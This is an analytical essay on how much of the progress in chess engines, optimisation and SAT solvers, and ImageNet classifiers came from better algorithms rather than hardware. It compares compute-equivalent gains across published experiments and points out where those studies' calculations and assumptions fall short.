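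A CCRL rating of 2850 doesn't necessarily mean the same playing strength as a human rating of 2850. CCRL ratings come from games between programs, while Kasparov's came from games between people, and Elo differences predict scores only among players whose ratings are linked by games.

### Why Elo per doubling is not a constant

Chess programmers often say that doubling an engine's speed is worth 70 Elo points. If that were true at all speeds, converting a rating gain into a compute gain would be easy. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos tested the rule by playing Houdini 3, a leading engine of 2013, against a copy of itself that searched twice as many nodes. He played 5,000 games at each of the lowest node counts and about 1,000 at the highest. Hippke's Stockfish 8 test used almost the same node counts, so the two engines can be compared.

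| Nodes per move | Houdini 3, Elo gained | Stockfish 8, Elo gained |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | not tested |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 | 335 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 277 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 | 175 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 134 | 67 |
| 1 million to 2 million | 93 | 35 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 | 28 |
| 4 million to 8 million | 78 | 20 |

The Stockfish column is noisy, since many of its entries come from only 100 games, but both columns fall steeply. The number of positions grows exponentially with the number of moves an engine looks ahead, so each doubling adds about the same small amount of depth, which matters less when the search is already deep. Draws also become more common as play improves, and two players who mostly draw can't be far apart in Elo. In Laskos's games, draws rose from 16 per cent at the lowest level to 64 per cent at the highest.

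The same Elo gain from better software can equal very different increases in compute, depending on how many nodes the engine searches per move. By the Houdini figures, an engine at 2,000 nodes a move could gain 150 points from about 1.4 times the compute, but at 2 million nodes a move it would need almost four times. Anyone who converts Elo into compute therefore has to specify the number of nodes per move.

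Converting rating gains into equivalent compute becomes unreliable at the top of the range. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480*, found that Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, gained only 1 to 7 points per doubling above 400,000 nodes a move. More recently, Blass's *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* put the gain for today's top engines at almost nothing. If doubling the compute adds one point, a 20-point improvement is equivalent to a millionfold increase in compute, but the size of that figure is due more to the rating scale than to the software.

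Laskos extrapolated his curve to infinitely many doublings and got a rating of about 4870 for perfect play. Another member of the forum summed the gains per doubling given by Laskos's own rule of thumb and got between 4540 and 4600. Both formulas fit the measured range reasonably well, but they disagree by about 300 points at the limit, so neither is much help in setting a compute threshold for play far above what engines have achieved.

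### The old engine on the new machine

The other half of Christiano's experiment was much harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) wanted to use Fritz, a strong commercial engine of the 1990s, but the old versions couldn't communicate with modern testing software. Hippke instead used Rebel 6, a compatible engine from a series that had won a world computer championship in 1992. It played Stockfish overnight on a modern machine and lost all 1,000 games.

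A player who loses every game has no measurable rating. Hippke expected Rebel to draw about one game in 2,199 against Stockfish 13, based on published ratings of 2415 for Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium and 3544 for Stockfish 13. Collecting ten draws would have taken about fifteen days. Rebel is stronger than 2415 on a modern machine, but evidently not by enough to make its rating measurable against Stockfish 13.

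So Hippke chose engines released closer together, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer version, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Over the same eight years, the speed of Stockfish on a good desktop processor costing under $1,000 rose from 10 million to 78 million nodes a second, a factor of about 8. It is not quite certain that the newer version was Stockfish 13. The text of the post names that version throughout, but the command printed with the method starts a file called sf14.exe, and nothing else in the post shows which version played.

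Stockfish 3 gained 189 points when given eight times the compute. The gap between versions 3 and 13 was 379 points on the CCRL list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so Hippke concluded that compute explained 30 to 50 per cent of the progress and algorithms the rest.

This calculation seems to be wrong. Both gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, so software accounts for all of the 379 or 631 points, and the hardware gain is additional. If the points add up, total progress was 189 + 379 = 568 points, of which hardware contributed a third. With the larger gap, hardware's share falls to 23 per cent. Even that is probably too high, since Stockfish 13 would gain fewer points than Stockfish 3 from the same eightfold speed-up.

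Christiano eventually got his comparison with Fritz, from graphs that Hippke made for him. Fritz had won the 1995 world computer championship. According to Christiano, somebody with Stockfish 8 could have won it with about 50 times less compute, and somebody with the old software and modern hardware could have won it for far less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on compute. By this measure, software progress was several times less important than hardware progress. But he reached the opposite conclusion for play at the 2015 standard, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance". He added that a comparison with Deep Blue would have given software a much larger factor than 50.

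A more recent test supports the second half of his reading. *The future of computer chess* (Zhukov, 2025) reports a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish without a neural network. Both ran on a 2020 machine, and Fruit had a thousand times as long to think. Stockfish won decisively. Without the number of games and the time per move, it is hard to say how firm the result is, but a compute-equivalent gain below 1,000 looks unlikely.

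These results imply very different rates of improvement for the same game. A factor of 50 between 1995 and 2016 means that the compute requirement halved every 3.7 years. The factor of 32 between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 means a halving every 1.6 years. For Fruit, a factor of more than 1,000 over fifteen years means a halving at least every 1.5 years. The periods differ, so some of the variation may be real change in the pace of programming progress. But the slow rate was measured at the 1995 standard of play and the fast ones at modern standards, as expected if the gain depends on scale.

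### What the chess tests leave out

The gap between 631 and 379 points shows how much testing an engine against its own relatives can inflate its rating. This inflation does little harm when the Stockfish team uses self-play to find out whether a change helps, but it matters a great deal when comparing software with hardware. If Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from three doublings, about 63 each, then the five doublings in the 32-fold figure would gain 315 at that rate, which is much closer to 379 than to 631. Hippke's Stockfish 8 curve and the Houdini table also rest on self-play, so both probably exaggerate what a doubling is worth against other opponents.

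Hippke kept each game to 30 seconds or less, and expected the result to hold for longer games but didn't test it. Each doubling of thinking time adds less strength than the one before, so multiplying an old engine's time by 32 may help it less when moves take three minutes than it does in blitz.

Memory is a harder problem. Hippke estimated that working memory changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. The stored endgame tables, which take up 140 terabytes, add about 50. But these figures are for an existing engine, and memory also affects what engines people can write. In the thread where Zhukov posted, Christopher Whittington, who programmed chess for 8-bit computers, objected that neural evaluation and several important search techniques depend on plentiful memory. He guessed that hardware made most of the software progress possible. If he is right, a good part of what is counted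 as software progress in the matches belongs in Christiano's third category.

The chess tests count the compute used to run the programs but not the compute used to train them. Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions since version 12, so the factor of 32 for Stockfish 13 leaves out the compute that trained its network. Stockfish 8 has no network, so Christiano chose it for the comparison with Fritz. In Go, the omission would be very large. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, a neural-network program, plays at about 2300 Elo on one processor core while running a single trial continuation per move. Old programs can't reach that rating even on large clusters. But nobody could have trained KataGo's network on the computers of twenty years earlier, and its software would have been unusable then without the trained network.

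A poor fit between program and machine can also hide a gain. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero needed about twice the compute of Stockfish 8 to play at 3000 Elo on an old Pentium, because neural networks run badly on slow processors without graphics chips. Rewriting Stockfish 8 for old hardware would probably make it run a few times faster there, too.

### Modern engines on very slow machines

Nobody seems to have run a full match with a 2025 or 2026 engine on hardware from the 1980s or 1990s. But Zhukov quoted an estimate that Stockfish 17.1, released in 2025, would match the best human players at only about 100 nodes a second. Someone had run Stockfish 6 on a 386 at about 1,000 nodes a second, and version 17.1 searches about 35 per cent as many nodes a second on the same machine. A 386 would therefore reach about 350 nodes a second, enough for a rating above 3000. The estimate doesn't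 account for memory, and its author conceded that a 286, which might reach 100 nodes a second, couldn't hold the neural network.

Strong play doesn't require a big program. ice4, which fits into 4,096 bytes, has a CCRL rating of 3151. However, that rating comes from modern hardware, and the 4,096 bytes don't include the memory ice4 uses while running.

The hardest question to settle in the thread was how many rating points a programmer could add today to a much weaker machine, the Mephisto Nigel Short, without changing its hardware. This 1993 chess computer has an 8-bit processor running at 5 MHz, 8 kilobytes of working memory and a rating of 1950. One participant in *The future of computer chess* (2025) guessed at least 200 points. Another expected about 100, because modern methods for skipping bad moves help mainly in deep searches, and this machine examines only 500 to 600 positions a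 second. In an earlier thread, *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* (2020), somebody had claimed that Stockfish with its neural network would be at least 500 points better than any such machine.

The lower guesses would mean that three decades of chess programming had achieved very little at this scale. With three minutes a move, the machine examines about 100,000 positions, and at that level doubling the compute gained Houdini about 156 points. A gain of 100 to 200 points would therefore equal a factor of about two in compute, compared with more than a thousand for Stockfish against Fruit on a modern machine. Hippke also suspected in 2020 that any program can do only so much on a very slow machine, and guessed that software would never reduce the minimum compute required by more than three orders of magnitude.

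### How much of the progress came from computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) reached a very different answer using statistics. For *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, they collected the ratings and speeds of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. In a regression on 31 programs, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, and differences in computing power explained 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. They attributed the remaining 12 per cent to other factors, such as better algorithms.

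This 88 per cent and the third or less that follows from the Stockfish matches do not measure the same share. Software also improved between 1957 and 2019, and the regression has no separate variable for it, so the 242 points include whatever software contributed in step with the hardware. Thompson and colleagues accept this in part, describing their result as the contribution of computing power and, implicitly, of the algorithm changes needed to use it. They defend the causal claim by citing experiments in each field in which more computing improved results. Those experiments show that compute helps, but not how much of the historical improvement it accounts for.

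The regression also assumes that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, which comes to 73 per doubling at every speed, while Houdini's gain per doubling fell from 303 to 78. These results are compatible because each engine gains less from each doubling as speed rises, but programmers keep replacing engines with ones that play better at the same speed. A line through one point from each engine's curve can therefore stay straight for sixty years, though nobody could have followed it by running a single engine on bigger computers.

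Another difficulty is that Thompson and colleagues measured compute for chess in positions per second. An engine that spends twice as long on each position, and plays better as a result, therefore appears in the data to have half the computing power. For Go they counted floating-point operations per second instead. Ten times the compute went with a similar gain of 246 points, but compute explained only 49 per cent of the variation. It explained 73 to 94 per cent for weather forecasts, 85 per cent for BP's success in drilling for oil and 87 per cent for protein folding, though the protein-folding figure came from only five systems.

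### Solvers for optimisation and logic

Outside games, the longest record on fixed hardware comes from mixed-integer programming. The task is to find the best solution to a set of linear constraints when some of the quantities must be whole numbers, as in assigning crews to flights. The commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi were released in numbered versions, so anyone with a licence can rerun the old ones. Grace describes one of the tests run by Robert Bixby, who helped found the companies behind both. In it, CPLEX versions from 1991 to 2007 solved 1,852 real problems, and their speed roughly doubled every year.

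*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used his data for a longer period and found a doubling every 13 months over 21 years. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) estimates a 780,000-fold speed-up from software between 1991 and 2015, and about a 570,000-fold speed-up from hardware between 1993 and 2015. Some of the software gain came in large steps. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), a single new version brought an almost tenfold speed-up when its programmers added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional solutions. The chart labels that step "Mining Theoretical Backlog", meaning that the mathematics was already known but nobody had programmed it.

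A later comparison found a much slower pace. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found that software for mixed-integer problems had become about 50 times faster, while hardware had become about 20 times faster. For linear programming, which doesn't require any variables to be whole numbers, software had become only about 9 times faster. They stress that the numbers vary widely between problems and considerably understate software progress, since modern solvers finish many problems in seconds that the old ones couldn't finish in any reasonable time. Those problems have no speedup ratio to include in an average, as with Rebel's 1,000 lost games.

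Cutting off slow runs causes a similar bias in Bixby's data. If a solver has to stop after a fixed time, an old version that would have taken a year counts as taking only the time limit. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* treats the 13-month figure as conservative for this reason, and as sensitive to the limit chosen.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran an experiment very close to Christiano's design, a year before he proposed it. SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. They ran three solvers dating from 2016 to 2019 on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and three dating from 1996 to 2003 on a server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number of problems solved.

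| Solver | Computer of 1999 | Computer of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and old solvers on the new computer solved 80. When Fichte and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of a group's three solvers solved it, both groups reached 124. They found no clear winner and concluded that software had mattered at least as much as hardware.

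Twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp solve three more problems, but siege 56 more. MapleSat19, the winner of the 2019 SAT Race, came first on the new computer but last of the three modern solvers on the old one, so the ranking of the best programs depended on the machine. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected its data structures and its tuning for modern hardware, which would be a form of adaptation to bigger computers. The test can't give a compute factor because it counts solved problems and doesn't find the computer speed at which one solver would match another.

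Grace's 2013 survey covered SAT, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. She estimated that algorithms contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware to the gains in most of these areas. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with hardware responsible for roughly half. Much of this evidence comes from historical records, so the split between hardware and algorithms is less precise than in a test on matched hardware. She couldn't separate the two for factoring, and the figures she found for machine learning measure accuracy, which doesn't convert into compute.

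Her SAT figures, from competitions held between 2007 and 2011, are on fixed hardware and show only 5 to 15 per cent improvement a year. Progress again varied greatly with difficulty. Among randomly generated problems, by one of her two measures, types that had taken under a second took about 1.6 times as long two years later, while types that had taken over 100 seconds took about an eighth of the time. Programmers had presumably concentrated on the hard problems.

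Grace also warned about selection. Because people notice and write about fast progress, she trusted competitions more than histories compiled afterwards. Her most extreme example comes from one of those histories, a report arguing for more funding of large simulations. It credited algorithms with a ten-millionfold speed-up in simulating magnetic materials between 1970 and 1995, and hardware with a factor of 1,000. The figures for mixed-integer programming may have a milder form of the same problem. Sherry and Thompson complained that the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had based a broad conclusion about algorithms on linear solvers alone.

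| Task | Period | Software gain | Hardware gain | Time for software to halve the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating magnetic materials | 1970–1995 | 10 million | 1,000 | 1.1 years |
| Mixed-integer programming, CPLEX and Gurobi | 1991–2015 | 780,000 | 570,000 | 1.2 years |
| Blitz chess, Stockfish 3 to 13 | 2013–2021 | 32 | 8 | 1.6 years |
| Mixed-integer programming, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 | 3.4 years |
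| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 | 6 years |
| SAT competitions | 2007–2011 | 5 to 15% a year | not measured | 4 to 14 years |

The halving times assume steady progress, which is a simplification, as the cutting-plane jump alone shows. Even so, the rates differ too much for a forecaster to apply one task's rate to another. Over twenty years, a compute requirement that halves every 1.2 years falls by a factor of about 100,000, while one that halves every six years falls by a factor of ten.

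## Retraining image classifiers to a 2012 standard

For neural networks, researchers can measure an algorithmic efficiency gain by retraining old and new designs and stopping each when it reaches the same accuracy. Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, with 1.28 million in the training set. A network's top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which its first guess is right. Its top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right category is among its five best guesses.

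AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2012, set off the wave of interest in neural networks. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives it 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a top-1 accuracy of 58 per cent. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how little training compute later networks needed to match the 79.1 per cent top-5 accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet. That standard is a little below the 83.0 per cent reported in the original paper, which may have used a different test procedure.

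### Counting the operations

A training run goes through the whole set of photographs many times, and each pass is called an epoch. For every photograph the program first makes a guess, then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter. The backward step takes about twice as many operations as the guess, so

training compute = 3 × operations per guess × photographs × passes.

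AlexNet uses 0.77 billion operations to classify an image, and its training took 90 passes through the training data, or 2.7 × 10^17 operations in total. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 Google network, uses 0.39 billion operations per image and reached AlexNet's accuracy after four passes, or 6.0 × 10^15 operations, which is 44 times fewer.

Hernandez and Brown trained fifteen networks, including AlexNet, mostly using example code and suggested settings from the software library PyTorch, with very little tuning. The figures for EfficientNet came from its developers. The table lists the networks that held the record for least compute, with publication dates from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of the results.

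| Network | Published | Passes | Operations per guess (billions) | Gain from fewer passes | Gain from fewer operations per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
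| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The record-setting models reduced training compute in different ways. GoogLeNet used more than twice as many operations per photograph as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh of the passes. The ShuffleNets used very few operations per photograph but needed more passes. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the operations per pass.

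Ten of the networks, including some famous ones, never held the record. VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50 needed 1.4 and 1.2 times as much compute as AlexNet. ResNet-50, whose shortcuts between layers became standard in later designs, needed about twice as much as the older GoogLeNet. Their designers wanted higher accuracy and had no reason to minimize the compute needed to reach the 2012 level. The lowest known compute requirement for that level therefore stayed the same from 2014 to 2017, although image classifiers improved a great deal in those years.

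Hernandez and Brown credit the gain to sparser connections, the shortcuts, batch normalisation (which keeps signals inside the network on a steady scale), automated search for good designs, and networks of a suitable size. The evidence for dividing the credit this way is mostly indirect, though they did test size and found that shrinking ResNet-50 made it 2.1 times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's level of performance. The factor of 44 covers only the final training run, so it excludes the compute used in the automated search that produced EfficientNet.

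### How far the 44 depends on choices

AlexNet reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 passes, and the remaining 28 passes added 0.3 points. If Krizhevsky's team had stopped at 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. Their comparison counts AlexNet's whole training run, but counts every other network's training only until it matches AlexNet's final accuracy. The 44-fold gain is therefore the ratio of a first-achievement requirement to a best-known requirement, and part of it comes from the 28 passes that barely improved AlexNet.

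The learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is, made a bigger difference. Programmers usually lower it during training. Under PyTorch's suggested schedule, which cuts it tenfold every 30 passes, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at the 31st pass, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

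Hernandez and Brown left AlexNet on its original stepped schedule, so their comparison reflects changes in the training schedule as well as the network. That is reasonable for a measure of all software progress, but it makes the dates unclear. The 2014 entry for GoogLeNet combines a 2014 network with a training recipe they settled on years later, and people using GoogLeNet in 2014 may well have needed more compute than the entry shows.

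EfficientNet's warm-up, the period when the learning rate gradually rises, was also shortened for the comparison, from the usual five passes through the training data to one. The network needed only four passes in all, so two more would have reduced the gain from a factor of 44 to 30.

Other choices lower the figure of 44. Researchers tune networks for final accuracy, so the newer ones could probably have reached AlexNet's level sooner with settings chosen for speed. The copy of AlexNet also started from better initial parameters than the original did. Hernandez and Brown think 44 is more likely too low than too high.

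Efficiency rose by a factor of 44, or log₂ 44 = 5.46 doublings, in the 83.9 months from 1 June 2012 to 28 May 2019, so it doubled every 15.4 months. A straight line through all six record-holders on a logarithmic scale gives 15.8 months, which rounds to the reported 16. With a gain of 30, the endpoints give 17 months. The doubling time is much less sensitive to these choices than the gain itself. On all three estimates, software improved faster than hardware under the original Moore's law, whose two-year doubling gives a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

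### Other standards and other tasks

One accuracy level could easily be unrepresentative, so Hernandez and Brown repeated the comparison at ResNet-50's level, 92.9 per cent top-5 accuracy. EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger network than b0, reached it after 71 passes. Hernandez and Brown report a tenfold gain in four years and a doubling time of 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months at AlexNet's level.

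The agreement is uncertain because the figures in OpenAI's public list are inconsistent. The list gives a tenfold reduction in training compute over four years, which means efficiency doubled every 14 months. But it also gives the training compute as 17 units for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a factor of 23. EfficientNet-b1 uses about as many operations per prediction as AlexNet, so 71 passes through the training data should take a little over two units, about three times the listed figure. That figure may omit the factor of 3 for training, in which case the gain would be 7 or 8 and the doubling time about 17 months after all.

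Gains in translation came much faster. In 2017 the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched Seq2Seq, a system from three years earlier, at translating English into French with 61 times less training compute. That factor is calculated from 4.0 × 10^19 operations for Seq2Seq and 3.3 × 10^18 for the Transformer's full run, which had matched Seq2Seq about 20 per cent of the way through. Part of the gain arises because Seq2Seq was an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose outputs are combined, and this way of improving accuracy uses a lot of compute. The Transformer matched a stronger 2016 translation system with 9 times less compute, one year later.

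A year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero reached the same level at Go with 8 times less compute. OpenAI retrained its program for the video game Dota 2 with 5 times less compute after two months. In each case, one laboratory was repeating its own recent work, and Hernandez and Brown warn against treating those rates as the pace of a whole field.

They separately measured the compute needed to run a trained classifier, which is what Moravec's thresholds refer to. A ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times fewer operations per photograph after five years, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. The ShuffleNet in the table above saves only a factor of 5.5, so the 18-fold figure presumably comes from a smaller version. EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50 with 10 times fewer operations after three and a half years, a doubling every 13 months.

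Training and running compute improved at similar rates in these examples, but one can fall while the other rises. GoogLeNet cut the compute for training by a factor of 4.3 while raising the compute for each guess. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) compares networks that use about the same number of operations per guess. AlexNet had a top-1 accuracy of 56.5 per cent in 2012, and EfficientNet-B1 had 79.1 per cent in 2019. A version of EfficientNet-B1 trained on extra photographs reached 81.5 per cent with the same running compute. Among only the most accurate networks, running compute rose, and EfficientNet-L2 used over 700 times as many operations per guess as AlexNet.

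### The gain before the first success

All of these measurements start with a system that had already succeeded. Hernandez and Brown argue that the first success itself involved a larger efficiency gain, which nobody has measured. No program before AlexNet had classified ImageNet photographs as accurately. An older program could in principle have matched it if enlarged enough, but the compute required might have been enormous. If the best program of 2011 would have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, the requirement fell a thousandfold in 2012, and a record that begins with AlexNet omits that drop.

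OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* describes algorithms that reduce the resources needed for a new capability from totally infeasible to merely high. For example, DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games, might have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. Earlier still, the only known method for some tasks was to try every possibility, and the gain from there to a practical program is astronomical.

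The argument is right about the direction of the error, since a measurement that begins just after a breakthrough will understate the longer trend. But the size of the error is guesswork, because nobody has trained a pre-2012 program at the necessary scale, and its accuracy might have levelled off below the target however much compute it got. Hernandez and Brown suggest that new capabilities could account for a further factor of 100 or more. They concede that such comparisons sometimes give an astronomical number without much meaning, and recommend plotting accuracy against compute instead.

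### Why the accuracy level matters

Their plots show how strongly a gain can depend on the target. VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet at every accuracy level that both networks reached. At 79.1 per cent, the highest level AlexNet reached, the gain from AlexNet to VGG-11 is 0.72, which is a loss. For a target of 85 per cent, the gain is infinite, because VGG-11 went on to 86.8 per cent and AlexNet can't reach 85 without modification.

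The same thing happens to a lesser degree with most pairs of networks. Accuracy rises quickly at the start of training and then flattens out. Both networks reach an easy target while their accuracy is still rising quickly, so the old one needs only somewhat more compute than the new one. But the old network's accuracy has nearly flattened out by the time it approaches a hard target, so closing even a small gap takes a vast amount of compute.

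Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to avoid dependence on a single target by using statistics. They retrained nothing. They collected the reported accuracy, training compute and number of training images for about a hundred ImageNet networks, and fitted the formula

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute),

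D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images).

Accuracy here is top-1, and compute and the number of images are given as multiples of what AlexNet used. Both σ(C) and σ(D) lie between 0 and 1, so too little compute or too little data limits accuracy. The terms containing the year represent improvements in algorithms.

Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2 = 0.107 to C, and a year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159. Better algorithms therefore add as much as a doubling of compute every 0.107 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamplings of the data and got an average of nine months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4 to 25 months. They also estimate that algorithms contributed between 25 and 70 per cent of the improvement from one well-known network to another, and that overall they contributed about as much as compute.

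Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, call their nine-month doubling time consistent with the 16-month result because 16 lies inside their interval. Over seven years, though, a nine-month doubling time compounds to a factor of about 650 and a 16-month one to 38. The ends of the interval correspond to factors of about 10 and about 10 million, so the data rule out very little.

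Erdil and Besiroglu also used their formula to work out how fast the compute requirement fell for particular accuracy levels. The last column of the table converts each halving time into a gain over seven years.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) | Gain over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 1,900 |
| 70% | 7.5 | 2,500 |
| 80% | 6.7 | 5,900 |
| 84% | 5.4 | 53,000 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 10^38 |

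The halving times vary about tenfold with the 88 per cent row included, but by a factor of only 1.4 from 60 to 84 per cent. Under the formula, even unlimited compute could not have raised accuracy above 85.6 per cent in 2012 with AlexNet's number of training images, because σ(D) was σ(1.783), or 0.856. A target of 84 per cent was just below that ceiling and would have required roughly 400 million times AlexNet's compute. By 2019 the ceiling had risen to 87 per cent and the requirement had fallen to about 4,000 times AlexNet's compute. A target of 88 per cent was above the ceiling in both years without more images, so a halving time for it means very little.

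Erdil and Besiroglu partly attribute the gap between nine and 16 months to Hernandez and Brown's easy target, but their own table contradicts this. At AlexNet's top-1 accuracy of about 60 per cent, their formula gives 7.7 months, less than half of 16. The corresponding 1,900-fold gain is more than 40 times the gain Hernandez and Brown found by training networks.

Their other explanation is that retrained networks benefit from newer software libraries, so retraining understates the total improvement. Better libraries mostly let a chip perform more operations per second without changing the number of operations that training requires. They would affect the result only where Erdil and Besiroglu had to estimate compute from training time by assuming that chips ran at a fixed fraction of their top speed.

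The two studies also cover different networks. Erdil and Besiroglu left out retrained copies and networks designed by automated search, which would exclude EfficientNet. They took at most three of the best networks from each paper, so they had few examples of recent networks built to use little compute and reach only moderate accuracy. The retraining experiment is much better evidence for the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. For accuracy above 80 per cent, the statistical estimate at least shows the direction of the gain. Its fit was unstable, since several quite different sets of coefficients matched the data almost equally well. The formula also assumes a constant pace of progress, because there was too little data to test for anything else.

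How much a new technique helps also depends on the size of the system. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and added modern techniques one by one. The error rate fell by more than half with no extra compute or data. But a miniature vision transformer, which applies the Transformer design to images, did badly with the same small amount of compute. Some of the advances that had improved image classifiers by 2022 would have been useless on the computers of 1989.

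### ImageNet since 2019

OpenAI invited researchers to add new records to its public list, but the last entry for AlexNet's level of accuracy is still EfficientNet, from May 2019. Later work has mostly measured training time at higher accuracies, and training time depends on more than the number of operations.

*EfficientNetV2* (2021) shows that training time and operation count can fall by very different factors. Under the same training settings, the new network trained 4.1 times as fast as EfficientNet-B7, which was about 85 per cent accurate. The new network used 37 per cent fewer operations, a factor of only 1.6, so much of the extra speed must have come from operations that suit the hardware better. Starting with small images and enlarging them during training had already cut B7's training time from 139 hours to 54 and slightly raised its accuracy.

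Keeping the processors busy also saves time. In *FFCV*, Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues (2023) sped up the loading of photographs and trained a ResNet-50 to 75 per cent top-1 accuracy in 20 minutes on one machine. This saves money for anyone who pays by the hour, but the network still does the same calculations. Stanford DAWN, a university research project, kept a leaderboard for reaching 93 per cent top-5 accuracy. In September 2018 a team on the leaderboard trained a ResNet-50 in 19 minutes for $62, and in March 2020 another team trained almost the same network in under three minutes for $14. Very little of that improvement can be due to the network's design.

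*EfficientTrain++* (2024) reports training about 1.5 times as fast on ImageNet by changing the order in which a network is trained on easier and harder material. The accuracy of one small vision transformer also rose from 80.3 to 81.0 per cent. These factors can't simply be multiplied, because each is measured from a different baseline and nobody has shown that the methods work equally well together.

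AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms, gives a cleaner comparison because it fixes the network, the data, the hardware and the target accuracy. Entries may change how the program adjusts the parameters. In the first round, described in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), the standard method took 91 per cent of the time allowed on a vision transformer for ImageNet, and the winning entry, Distributed Shampoo, took 43 per cent. The change in training algorithm alone made training 2.1 times as fast on this task, but averaged over eight tasks, the winner was only about 28 per cent faster.

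The results of the next round show how much training time depends on the accuracy target. In that round, reported in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026), each entry had to use the same settings for all nine tasks. None of the 13 entries trained a ResNet-50 to the target of 77.4 per cent accuracy in time. When the organisers allowed 10 per cent more errors, which lowered the target to 75.2 per cent, six entries reached it. The fastest, a version of Schedule-Free AdamW, took 11 per cent of the time allowed. Reaching the original target would have taken that method more than nine times as long.

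On the vision transformer, the easier target even changed which method was better.

| Method | Share of time used, 77.3% target | Share of time used, 75.0% target |
|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Schedule-Free AdamW was 1.2 times slower than NAdamW at the harder target and 1.9 times faster at the easier one. Both methods ran on the same machine with the same network, so the reversal can't come from uncertain compute estimates or old settings. How much more efficient one method is than the other therefore depends on the target accuracy, which has to be given to within a couple of points.

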